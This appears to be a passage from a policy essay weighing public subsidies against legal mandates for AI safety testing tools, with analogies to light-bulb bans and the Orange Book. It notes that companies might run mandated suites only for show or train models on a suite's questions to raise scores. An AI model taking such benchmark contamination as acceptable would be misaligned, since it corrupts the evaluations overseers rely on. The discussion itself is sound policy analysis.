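A funder may have good reasons to support a tool that developers still doubt after seeing the evidence, mainly because a tool can be worth trying for the public even when its expected benefit to the company is too small. If 20 tools each have a 5% chance of working, and their chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one works. A funder could reasonably pay for all 20, provided it tests them and stops paying for the failures.

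Another reason to subsidize a tool is to prepare for later laws. A legislature can hardly require a test that doesn't exist, and a tool that nobody has maintained may take years to become usable. Public money can maintain a tool until there is demand for it. But the law may require something different from what the funder expected. Companies that prepared for the Orange Book's top class found that their government customers often dropped the requirement.

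Safety tools also have users other than developers. The UK AI Security Institute uses Petri in its own tests, and METR depends on Inspect. Researchers can run a suite on any model whose weights are public, whatever its developer thinks of the suite. A funder that counts only developers' use of a tool would miss this value. A funder that values these other uses should pay for what regulators and researchers need, which may not include the documentation and support that would attract a busy product team.

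Finally, tools can improve through use, as Inspect did when Apollo Research asked for new features. A subsidy can keep a weak tool going long enough to find users who will help fix it. But the sponsor of any bad tool can promise that it will get better, so a funder could set a limit of, say, two years, and continue the subsidy only if users have reported problems and the toolmaker has fixed them.

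Funders have to weigh all four arguments against other uses of the money. A free tool with official backing may discourage someone from building a better one, and a tool that doesn't work may make the companies running it feel safer and take fewer precautions.

### Requiring use by law

A mandate applies regardless of what developers believe about a tool or how much they gain from it, so it suits a tool that works but mostly benefits other people. A legal requirement also applies to every competitor, so a company that delays a release to investigate a bad result is less afraid of losing customers to a rival if the rival has to do the same.

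Allcott and Taubinsky used their online results to estimate how the bans on ordinary light bulbs would affect buyers who knew too little about energy costs or paid too little attention to them. By their estimate, a subsidy of $3 per package would have left people better off by about $0.26 per package sold, while a ban would have left them worse off by $0.44. Many people still preferred the old bulbs after seeing the energy costs, and a ban would have taken away a choice they had good reason to make.

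That calculation left out pollution and other harm to third parties. If each package of ordinary bulbs had caused more than $3.60 of such harm, the ban would have done more good than harm. Harm to third parties is the main reason to worry about dangerous AI systems, so the case for a mandate is stronger for AI safety tools than it was for bulbs. But a mandate would force a tool on companies whose products it doesn't suit. The insurance company described earlier, which rents its model, might have to run tests written for developers that train their own.

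The greatest risk is that companies will use the tools in name only, as when companies wrote documents only to satisfy the Orange Book's evaluators. If a law requires a company to run a certain suite, the easiest way to comply is to run it and file the results. The company may also train its model on the suite's questions, which would improve its scores but make them less informative to the public. Lawmakers might be slow to replace the suite because changing a law takes time.

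Lawmakers could require a company to state before testing which results would delay a release, and to let an auditor compare that statement with what the company did. The law would not have to name a tool. The comparison could be part of audits required by laws like the one in Illinois. A company could still set its limits so high that no result would reach them, so the auditor would need the authority to reject such limits.

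A regulator could also test a company's whole process by planting a fault in a version that the company won't release. Only a few senior staff would know about it, and the regulator would see whether the usual tests found the fault and whether anyone stopped the launch. The company could use any tools it liked, including free ones, but a tool installed only for show would do little to help it pass. The drill would work only if the engineers couldn't tell it from an ordinary release, which would be hard to arrange in a small company where everyone knows what everyone else is working on.
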